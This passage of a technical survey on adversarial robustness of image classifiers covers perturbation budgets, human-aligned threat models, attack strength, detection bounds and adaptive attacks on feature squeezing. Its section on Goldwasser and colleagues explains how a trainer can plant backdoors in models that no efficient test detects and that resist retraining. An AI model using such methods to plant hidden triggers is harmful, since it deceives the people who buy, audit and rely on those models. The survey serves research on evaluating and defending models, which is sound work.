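Next they gave the successful automated images to several networks. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. These two figures come from only about 21 images, so the gap is roughly seven images against none. But the pattern held in other tests. At ε = 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the images and a defence called Binary-ABS on 8%, although Binary-ABS had shown 60% robust accuracy at that budget in its own evaluation. The researchers also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4,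 and larger budgets led to less agreement with people.

One of the models came with a proof that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, the model gives the test label at every point within ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated images, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave the altered image only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but the constant answer it guarantees is wrong when the change to the image also changes the digit.

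The result also suggests that the true label can change within the budget even when a dataset passes the separation test from the previous section. MNIST passes that test even at ε = 0.3, but at that budget a person with an image editor could change the true label of about a quarter of the digits.

Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because MNIST is tidier than most handwriting. Its digits are centred and straightened, so some features that people would never rely on predict the label well. The number of bright pixels, for instance, is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains one under changes of 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is either +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature x₂, either +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up dataset.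 A classifier that uses only x₂ keeps its high test accuracy under any change of up to 0.99, although a change slightly above 0.5 can reverse the true label. Training on rotated and shifted digits made real networks agree with people more often, but networks trained to resist large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

The experiment shows that the budget ε must be smaller than the smallest change that alters an image's class. That distance differs from image to image, and finding it requires showing altered images to people. The experiment used large budgets, 0.3 and 0.4, so it does not affect proofs at budgets too small to change any digit. The researchers chose MNIST because it was then the only image dataset on which networks could withstand budgets that large.

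### The usual budget for photographs

The same question arises for CIFAR-10 at the standard ε = 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled each of the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some had no recognisable object. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label.

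For these 727 images, about 7% of the test set, the assumption that the true label survives the attack fails at the usual budget. Benchmark scoring still treats the network's answer as an error, even when people cannot recognize the original object either. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they would correctly classify every image the network did, so 100% is an unreasonable target.

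The count of 727 is rough because the three people were all members of the research team. It also depends on the network under attack. Earlier work that the team cites found that images made against robust networks fool people more easily. This makes sense, since an attacker who cannot exploit a network's quirks has to change what the picture shows.

Requiring a perturbation to preserve an image's true label is weaker than requiring it to go unnoticed. In human trials for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers identified altered images more than half the time once ε reached 4/255, and over 80% of the time at 8/255.

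### Similarity as the judge sees it

If pixel distance is a poor stand-in for human judgement, one can try to put the judgement itself into the definition. Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, do this by splitting the human judge f₂ into two steps. The first, g₂, extracts the features that matter for the task, and the second assigns a label based on them. For a classifier f₁, the altered input x′ is adversarial if

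f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′), d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ and f₂(x) = f₂(x′)

where d₂ is a distance between the judge's features. Someone reading a handwritten 0 ignores the background, so a change to background pixels has a distance of zero however large it is in pixels. One of their conclusions is that a single unnecessary feature can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. If the classifier uses something that the judge ignores, an attacker can change it without moving x′ at all in the judge's terms.

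Nobody can write down g₂ for a person. Tramèr and colleagues explain why by proving that building a distance aligned with human judgement is as hard as solving the original task. A distance is aligned in this sense if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Given such a distance and one labelled image per class, a program could classify every image correctly by finding the nearest labelled image.

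Researchers therefore use approximations. Learned metrics such as LPIPS and DreamSim compare images by the internal features of a neural network, and DreamSim's designers tuned it on human judgements of similarity. But these metrics are neural networks too, and attackers can fool them, as Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. Their alternative, Projected Displacement, needs no extra network. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and write g(x, u) for the distance to that change. The threat of a perturbation δ is

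d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u. Suppose x has one unsafe direction, and the label changes after 10 units. A perturbation that moves 4 units that way and 50 units at right angles to it has a threat of 0.4, although its ℓ2 length is about 50. In practice, the unsafe directions point from x towards training images of other classes.

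Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate the measure with a photograph of a rose hip and four alterations, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in saturation leave a recognisable rose hip, while the fourth alteration produces a different class. No ℓ∞ budget can separate the fourth from the other three, but their threat values do. They report that the measure distinguishes safe changes from unsafe ones on ImageNet about as well as DreamSim. The set of permitted changes is convex, so PGD-style attacks can still project onto it, and Muthukumar and colleagues also adapted AutoAttack to it. The measure's weakness is that it depends on the training images, so it can miss a change of class if no training image lies in that direction.

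*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) measures its attacks with LPIPS and a similar metric. It states that a lower score is evidence of less measured distortion, not evidence that people would fail to notice the change.

### Attackers with no distance limit

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) takes a security perspective and defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to make the model err. The limits on that input depend on what the attacker wants and is able to do. Someone who uploads a pirated film can crop or mirror it freely as long as people will still watch it. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera. Neither attacker gains anything by staying within a fixed distance, such as 8/255, of an original.

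Under this approach, the judge for malware can be a virtual machine. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on PDFrate, a program that uses machine learning to detect malicious PDF files. The attackers altered malicious files until PDFrate classified them as harmless, and a virtual machine opened each file to check that it still did damage. The size of the alteration did not matter. The true label was easy to obtain, which is rarely the case for images.

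Brown and colleagues turned the idea into rules for a proposed contest, in which a model must tell birds from bicycles but may abstain. Attackers get the model's code and parameters and may submit any image, whether or not it is based on an existing photograph. They win if the model confidently answers "bird" for an image that every human judge agrees is clearly a bicycle, or the reverse. To stop a model from abstaining all the time, the rules require correct answers on 80% of a set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive 90 days would receive half the prize money. In the terms of the previous section, this is the error-region definition with no limit on distance, restricted to inputs that people find unambiguous. One confident mistake breaks the defence, so the result is pass or fail rather than a percentage. Surviving 90 days is evidence about how hard the attackers tried as much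 as about the model.

Others keep a limit but express it in human terms. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered image that people label as before, that the model gets wrong, and that people rate as real about as often as untouched images. Formally, if R is the rating people give, the average ratings of altered and original images must differ by at most a tolerance Δ. They set Δ at 0.2 on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and had 346 people rate 50 original and 50 altered photographs each. All six attacks failed the test:

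| Attack | Images that fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (recolours regions) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| cAdv (recolours regions) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| SemanticAdv (shifts hue and saturation) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| DiffAttack (image generator) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA (image generator) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP (image generator) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

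Even for AdvPP, the least noticeable of the six, the gap is over five times the tolerance. Earlier papers had claimed such attacks were imperceptible, often based on automatic quality scores, but NCF, the most noticeable attack, got the best scores. Among 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original, the one closest to human ratings rarely reached a correlation of 0.3 with them.

NCF's failure matters if a person reviews the images, because the garish colours reveal the attack. If nobody looks at them, a 92% success rate is a serious problem. Brown and colleagues' rules would count every image that fooled the model, provided all judges still agreed on what object it showed.

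### Robustness as a specification

With so many definitions in use, a common form helps to compare them. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, borrow one from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. A verification problem names a system, the environment it runs in and a property that must hold. Here the system is the model, the environment is the attacker, and the property is robustness. The model fails at x if some x* meets three constraints:

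- x* belongs to a set of admissible inputs;
- a chosen measure of difference between x and x* stays within a bound α;
- the model's behaviour changes in a stated way, by at least β.

The attack of Szegedy and colleagues fits this form. The admissible inputs are images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the measure is ℓ2 distance, and the behaviour is that the network gives the attacker's chosen label. But the form doesn't require admissible inputs to lie within a fixed distance of the original. For example, an attacker might control a program that renders pictures from a description of a scene, and be able to move objects in the scene but not edit the pixels directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly trains networks against visible changes in lighting or weather.

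A specification makes the choices explicit, but they can still be wrong. The MNIST model with the 87% guarantee met its specification, which required it to classify some 5s as 3s.

### Why researchers still use the ball

The norm ball has practical advantages that none of the alternatives fully match. Anyone can compute an ℓ∞ distance quickly and get the same answer, without recruiting human labellers. Attacks can project onto the ball with little computation, and proofs can cover all of it. Papers that use the same norm and ε can be compared directly, which makes leaderboards such as *RobustBench* possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accepts that norms are imperfect models of perception but defends them because they give an explicit threat model. Muthukumar and colleagues criticise norms but still call them a natural starting point.

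The ball can also serve as a minimum requirement. An attacker who can rotate or recolour an image can also make tiny pixel changes, so a model that fails inside a small ball also fails under the broader definitions, provided ε is too small to change the true label. But robustness inside the ball is little evidence of robustness to other changes. The network that NCF fooled on 92% of images was, according to *RobustBench*, the most robust of its architecture against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255.

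Tramèr and colleagues object that training a network to resist small changes may make it more vulnerable to invariance-based examples. On MNIST, even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to them than an undefended network. Nobody has shown the same for photographs at small budgets. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave the model's answer the same, lists whether robustness to small changes carries over to these large ones as an open question.

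## What surviving one attack proves, in theory

The definitions so far require a model to be right at every point of a perturbation set, but an experiment tries only some of those points. Uesato and colleagues give a formula for what the experiment can miss. For a model with parameters θ, the true adversarial risk is

L(θ) = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(x′, y) ]

where N(x) is the perturbation set around x and ℓ(x′, y) is the model's loss at x′ when the label is y. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the corrupted-instance risk. An attack f picks a single point f(x) from N(x), so the risk that it measures is

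L̂(θ, f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

The model's obscurity to the attack f is the difference, L(θ) − L̂(θ, f).

Obscurity is never negative, because the attack picks one of the points over which the maximum is taken. Its loss therefore cannot exceed the maximum, and the same inequality holds for the averages. Robust accuracy measured with an attack on a given set of test images is thus an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on those images. Ordinary test error can be too high or too low when the test set is small, and a larger set brings it closer to the true value. More test images do not correct the error of a weak attack, because the attack will miss adversarial examples on the new images too.

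Computing obscurity exactly requires the true risk, but a second attack gives a lower bound. For example, PixelDefend's accuracy fell from 75% to 10% under SPSA, so its obscurity to the original attack is at least 65 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if its obscurity to some efficient attack is low. They suggest asking whether a new defence's evaluation would find adversarial examples if any existed. One can often answer this from the design alone, before running a stronger attack.

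### Two attacks that miss

FGSM can fail even on a model whose input is a single number. Suppose the model outputs "+" when the score s(x) = 1 − 120x² is positive and "−" otherwise. The true label is "+" everywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and the attacker starts at x = 0 with a budget of 0.1. The slope of the score is −240x, so at x = 0 both the slope and the gradient of the loss are zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns x′ = 0, which the model labels correctly. But s(0.1) = −0.2, so the model is wrong at x′ = 0.1. On this input, FGSM measures a risk of 0, although the true risk is 1.

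PGD gets stuck in the same way if it starts exactly at 0. A random start fixes this, because at every other point the gradient leads outwards to a failure. But a random start would usually fail if the score were 1 between −0.09 and 0.09 and −1 outside that range. The gradient would then be zero almost everywhere, so PGD would stay where it started, and 90% of starting points are harmless.

Uesato and colleagues note that one can mask the gradient of any classifier by replacing its softmax with a hard maximum, which gives the top label a probability of 1. The predicted labels don't change, so neither does the true risk. But the loss becomes flat almost everywhere, so FGSM leaves the input where it is and measures only the ordinary error rate. A classifier can therefore have high accuracy under FGSM and a true robust accuracy of zero.

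Random search needs no gradient. In the example with s(x) = 1 − 120x², the model is wrong on about 9% of the interval, and fifty random tries have a 99% chance of finding a failure. Random search does badly when failures are rare. If they fill one billionth of the ball around an image, a million independent tries have a 99.9% chance of missing them all, and an even chance of finding one takes about 700 million tries. After a million misses, we can say with 95% confidence that failures fill less than about three millionths of the ball. That may be good enough if the only danger is random noise, but not if there is an attacker, who needs only one failure.

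Failures this rare can still be close to the original image. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is +1 or −1. Uniform random noise of up to ε per value changes the score with a standard deviation of 32ε. If the score is 192ε above the threshold, the noise must lower it by six standard deviations to change the label, which happens about once in a billion tries. FGSM changes every value in the direction that lowers the score, so it can lower the score by up to 3,072ε, and a change of only ε/16 per value is enough to reach the threshold.

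So FGSM and random search can each fail where the other succeeds, and surviving one does not imply surviving the other. PGD might still come close to the best possible attack on the networks that people train in practice, as Mądry and colleagues argue, but their argument rests on experiments.

### What follows from robustness over a whole set

The true risk never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. However, the risk measured with a particular attack can fall. Suppose that a one-dimensional model errs only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, and that the gradient of the loss at 0 is positive. Starting from 0, FGSM with a budget of 0.05 moves to 0.05 and finds an error, but with a budget of 0.1 it moves to 0.1, where the model is correct.

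The same rule converts a guarantee for one distance into a weaker guarantee for another. For any change v to d pixel values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖v‖∞

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when all values change by the same amount. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. A model that is robust to every ℓ2 change of size 0.5 is therefore robust to every ℓ∞ change of size 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, which is 2.3/255. To guarantee robustness at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, it would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. In the other direction, robustness at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, about 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one colour value.

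For ℓ2 radii between 0.031 and 1.74, neither ball contains the other. Croce and Hein (2019) study such cases in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. On ordinarily trained networks, none of the adversarial examples from their ℓ1 attacks lay inside the ℓ∞ ball, and none from the ℓ∞ attacks lay inside the ℓ1 ball. Earlier networks proven robust for one distance had no useful guarantee for the others.

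Croce and Hein then work out what two proofs together imply. Suppose a classifier is provably robust at x to ℓ1 changes up to ε₁ and to ℓ∞ changes up to ε∞, and neither ball contains the other. An adversarial change has to lie outside both balls, so it must alter some value by more than ε∞, and its changes must add up to more than ε₁. The change with the smallest ℓp size at these limits alters one value by ε∞ and spreads the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the other d − 1 values. The classifier is therefore robust to ℓp changes smaller than

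( ε∞ᵖ + (ε₁ − ε∞)ᵖ / (d − 1)ᵖ⁻¹ )^(1/p)

This holds for any classifier, but in high dimensions it adds little. Affine classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums plus a constant, do much better. Between two labels, such a classifier has a flat decision boundary. A flat boundary that misses both balls also misses every point on a straight line between them, so the guarantee extends to their convex hull. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the ℓ2 radius of that guarantee is √(ε₁ · ε∞), whatever the dimension. With d = 3,072, ε∞ = 8/255 and ε₁ = 2, the formulas give:

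| Basis of the guarantee | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| Each proof converted separately, the better of the two | 0.036 |
| Both proofs together, any classifier | 0.047 |
| Both proofs together, affine classifier | 0.251 |

Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, divide the input space into flat-sided regions and apply a single affine formula in each. The larger radius applies if the region around x is big enough. Croce and Hein therefore added a training penalty that pushes both the region borders and the decision boundaries away from the training images, in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance. They report that the resulting networks, trained on four datasets, were the first with non-trivial proofs of robustness for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at the same time.

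### From detecting attacks to classifying them

Many defences try to detect adversarial inputs and reject them instead of labelling them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the two tasks are equivalent up to a factor of two in the perturbation budget, if computing time is unlimited.

A detector here is a classifier that can also answer "rejected". It is robust at x up to distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and if, on every altered version within ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 and always gives a label:

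1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that point. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, and the detector is robust at x. If the detector gives x̂ a label, that label is correct. If it rejects x̂, the search must find a point that the detector accepts, because x is such a point and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector either rejects a point that close to x or labels it correctly, and the search returns only accepted points, so the label is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

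The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting any input that has a point within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε and the detector accepts the result, x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust around x, and it gives x̂ the same label because the detector accepted x̂, so x̂ is also labelled correctly. The detector is less accurate on unaltered images than the classifier, because it rejects those that lie close to a decision boundary.

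Limits on classifiers thus become limits on detectors at twice the budget. In the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the 19% ceiling for classifiers at a budget of 0.06 is also a ceiling for detectors at 0.12, again given 99% ordinary accuracy. (Tramèr's text halves the budget in this corollary, but his theorem requires doubling it.)

The search in step 2 is a hard optimisation problem when the detector is a neural network, so the construction does not give a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. He compared the accuracy claimed for 14 detectors at budget ε with that of the best known classifiers at ε/2. In 12 cases the claim implied a classifier far better than any known. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed at least 75% accuracy for their 2019 detector on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier at 1.45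 reached 30%. Feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and flags it if the model's output changes much, was claimed to reach at least 67% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, against 54% for the best classifier at 0.5. Raghuram and colleagues claimed 74% for their 2021 detector on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is far more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker can turn one digit into another.

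According to Tramèr, these figures arose mainly because most of the evaluations used fixed attacks. A few used adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak.

Tramèr's check assumes that unlimited computation at labelling time would not make classifiers far more robust. If it did, a good detector would be less surprising, because the classifier it implies needs no more training data than the detector, but needs a great deal of computation to label each image. He doubts that computation would help that much, because adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that the main limit is training data. This does not prove the assumption, but certified accuracy results, which no later attack can overturn, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier he cites reaches 39% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the certified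 detector reaches 37% at 8/255.

### Classifiers that only an unlimited attacker can fool

True adversarial risk counts every adversarial example, including those that nobody could find. Cryptographers instead consider whether an efficient attacker could succeed, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Trying every key would break most encryption, but the search would take far too long to be a practical threat.

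*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) applies this standard to classifiers by defining security as a game. A challenger trains a classifier, draws a test input x with label y, and gives both to the attacker, who may also query the classifier and draw further examples. The attacker wins by returning an x′ that differs from x in at most b bits and that the classifier gives a label other than y. The classifier may also answer "tampered", and the attacker then loses if x′ differs from x. If the attacker leaves x unchanged, any answer other than y counts as an error, so a classifier cannot do well by rejecting everything.

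The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature, a short string tied to a particular message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given valid signatures for other messages.

Garg and colleagues start with any classifier h that has a small ordinary error rate α but has adversarial examples. They build a new task in which each input consists of the original x, a signature of x, and the public key. The new classifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns h(x), and otherwise it answers "tampered". An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature for the changed version and cannot compute one. Changing only the signature doesn't help either, because x and its label stay the same.

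An attacker could still create a new pair of keys, sign the altered x and swap in the new public key. Garg and colleagues prevent this by storing the public key in an error-correcting code, which recovers the original key unless the attacker changes a sizeable share of the bits, more than the budget allows. Each example also gets its own pair of keys, so that a learner needs no information beyond the examples.

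Efficient attackers succeed against this classifier with probability at most α plus a negligible amount, even if they may change a constant fraction of the n bits that store the key. A computationally unlimited attacker needs far fewer changes. It finds an adversarial x′ for h, then tries every possible signature until it finds a valid one. It changes only the few bits where x′ differs from x and the bits of the signature, whose length grows much more slowly than n.

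Some systems, such as a car's traffic sign reader, must always give an answer. For these, Garg and colleagues design a second task with labels 0 and 1. Inputs with label 1 contain n copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 contain n copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which exceeds the budget, and can turn a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. Efficient attackers have almost no chance of forging one, but an unlimited attacker can forge one copy and succeed on every input with label 0. The true risk is therefore at least 1/2.

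In Uesato and colleagues' terms, both classifiers have high obscurity to every efficient attack. In an experiment, obscurity means the evaluation was too weak, but here it protects the classifiers because the theorem covers all efficient attacks, including those nobody has invented yet.

The protection depends on an unproven assumption. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The short signatures in these constructions need functions that are exponentially hard to invert. Garg and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Finding an adversarial example within b bits of x is a puzzle whose solution is easy to check. If attackers with unlimited computation solve such puzzles noticeably more often than efficient attackers do, and examples are easy to generate, then NP contains problems that are hard in typical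 cases as well as in the worst case, which nobody has proved.

It is an open question whether any natural task allows this protection, since ordinary photographs do not come with signatures. The protection is also known to fail in some cases. Garg and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody for inputs whose parts are statistically independent. When the limit on the attacker is how many parts may change, an efficient attack can find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of them.

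Limited computing power can hurt the defender too. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) traces this idea to Bubeck and colleagues, who used cryptographic assumptions to construct tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one. Garg and colleagues combine such a task with their signatures to create one where an attacker with unlimited computing power can fool any efficiently learned classifier almost every time, yet there is a classifier that is safe from efficient attackers.

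### A model that passes every efficient test

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses signatures for the opposite purpose. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

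The dishonest trainer produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, an efficient procedure can turn any input x into a nearby x′ that gets the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from one that the honest training method would have produced.

Their signature construction works on any classifier. It treats part of each input as a message and another small part as a possible signature, and adds a component that checks whether the signature is valid for the message. If it is, the component changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise the original classifier decides, as it does on practically all ordinary inputs. Someone with the signing key can change the answer for any input by altering only the signature part. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the altered classifier differs from the original,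 even with full access to its code. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs does not help find new ones. The construction needs only one-way functions.

Suppose the original classifier had no adversarial examples. The altered one has an adversarial example near every input, yet every efficient attack on it fails, including adaptive attacks with white-box access. Surviving every attack that anyone could run therefore does not prove that a classifier is robust.

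A person who reads the code might notice the signature check, however. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that withstands full inspection, though only for particular kinds of network. Its main version uses random Fourier features, a method in which each hidden unit computes

cos( 2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) )

The vector g and the number b are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights that combine the units. The dishonest trainer follows this method exactly and uses the correct data, but draws g and b from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to x shifts ⟨g, x⟩ + b in every unit by nearly a whole number plus one half. Each cosine then changes sign, and so does their total, which flips the label. Detecting the pattern is as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers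 relies on that problem being hard. A similar construction for a network with one layer of random ReLU units depends on a different hardness assumption.

This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version. Its key is x′ − x, the difference between a backdoored input and its original, so anyone who sees one such pair can attack every other input.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. An efficient checker that reads a network's weights and approves only robust networks must always reject a backdoored network, since it isn't robust. If the checker often approved the honestly trained network, it could be used to distinguish the two, which is impossible by assumption. So it must almost always reject the honest network too, even if that network is perfectly robust. The argument requires a training method that yields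 perfectly robust networks and for which someone can plant a backdoor that can't be detected by inspecting the weights, so it doesn't rule out certifying networks trained in other ways.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether an attacker without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples. Ordinary networks already have many adversarial examples, so the key might give its owner little advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples, but they acknowledge that their guarantee about copying is only relative to what an attacker could find anyway. The 2026 paper also presents a backdoor that no algorithm can detect, however much computing time it uses.

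A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor can still try to disable it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that the company can convert any network into an equivalent one, with one extra layer, that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Proof that the company ran the agreed training program on the agreed data is not enough either, unless it also covers the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. This disables the backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers it, but a company that knows the noise level in advance can design a backdoor with a larger trigger.

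## Published image defences attacked again, from feature squeezing onwards

The signature-based classifiers in the previous section are safe because a theorem covers every efficient attack on them. Most published image defences have no such theorem. Their designers ran some attacks, found that most failed, and reported the remaining accuracy. Since 2017, several teams have tested these defences again with their own attacks. Feature squeezing is worth following in detail because its designers replied to the people who attacked it, and both sides published measurements.

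### How feature squeezing works

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe that an image holds far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. They mainly use two kinds of squeezer, which are simple filters that remove some of this detail.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to a small number of levels. To keep b bits, the filter multiplies the value (on a 0–1 scale) by 2ᵇ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2ᵇ − 1. With 3 bits, a value of 0.62 becomes 4.34, then 4, then 4/7, or about 0.57. If an attacker lowers the pixel to 0.60, it still becomes 0.57, so the change has no effect. With 1 bit, every pixel turns black or white, depending on which side of 0.5 it lies. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are nearly black or white already, so 1-bit rounding cancels changes to them as large as 0.3.

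Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median value in the window. If an attacker turns one pixel white in a black area, the median stays black because the rest of the window is still black.

The two filters remove different kinds of change. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack, which makes small changes to many pixels, reduced an MNIST network's accuracy to 0%, and rounding to 1 bit restored it to 100%. Their ℓ0 attack makes large changes to a few pixels. Rounding left accuracy at 0% under this attack, while smoothing with a 3×3 window raised it to about 60%.

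The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version. It then compares the two lists of probabilities by adding up the absolute differences. The resulting score is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if they put all their probability on different labels. The detector takes the highest score over all the squeezers and rejects the image if it exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary images only, so that at most 5% of those would exceed it. They then tested the detector with eleven attacks, none of which took it into account:

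| Dataset | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Ordinary images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detector did much worse on some attacks than its averages suggest. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 98% of the images from each of Carlini and Wagner's attacks, but only 21% of those from FGSM, which is usually the weakest attack. Xu and colleagues suspected this was because FGSM makes larger changes, while their squeezers are suited to removing small ones.

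### An attack that takes the squeezers into account

Warren He and colleagues attacked an early version of feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it worked. They first attacked each squeezer separately. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they ran Carlini and Wagner's optimisation on the network without it. After each step, they checked whether the rounded version of the current image fooled the network. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. Median smoothing has a usable gradient, so they treated the filter as part of the network and attacked the two together.

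The combined detector required an image that gets the same wrong answer with and without squeezing. He and colleagues optimised the plain image and its smoothed version at the same time, and used the rounded version only to check whether an image had escaped detection. The attacks in this table succeeded on every image they tried:

| Defence | Dataset | Mean ℓ2 change, undefended | Mean ℓ2 change, defended |
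|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit rounding | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| 3×3 smoothing | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Combined detector | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| 3-bit rounding | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |

Smoothing did not force the attacker to make larger changes in these tests. A 5×5 filter on MNIST made the attack easier, with a mean change of 0.612, less than half that needed against an undefended network. Rounding forced larger changes only when it was severe. When it kept 3 or more bits on MNIST, the attack needed hardly any more change than on an undefended network.

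On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had a mean detection score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals. A threshold low enough to catch the typical attacked image would also reject the typical original.

On CIFAR-10, the combined detector took less distortion to beat than 3-bit rounding alone. This is odd, because an adversarial image that scores low enough to pass the detector will nearly always fool the network after rounding too. The search against rounding alone must have missed closer adversarial examples, so 0.945 overstates the protection that rounding gives. The MNIST figures may be too high for the same reason.

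### The designers' reply

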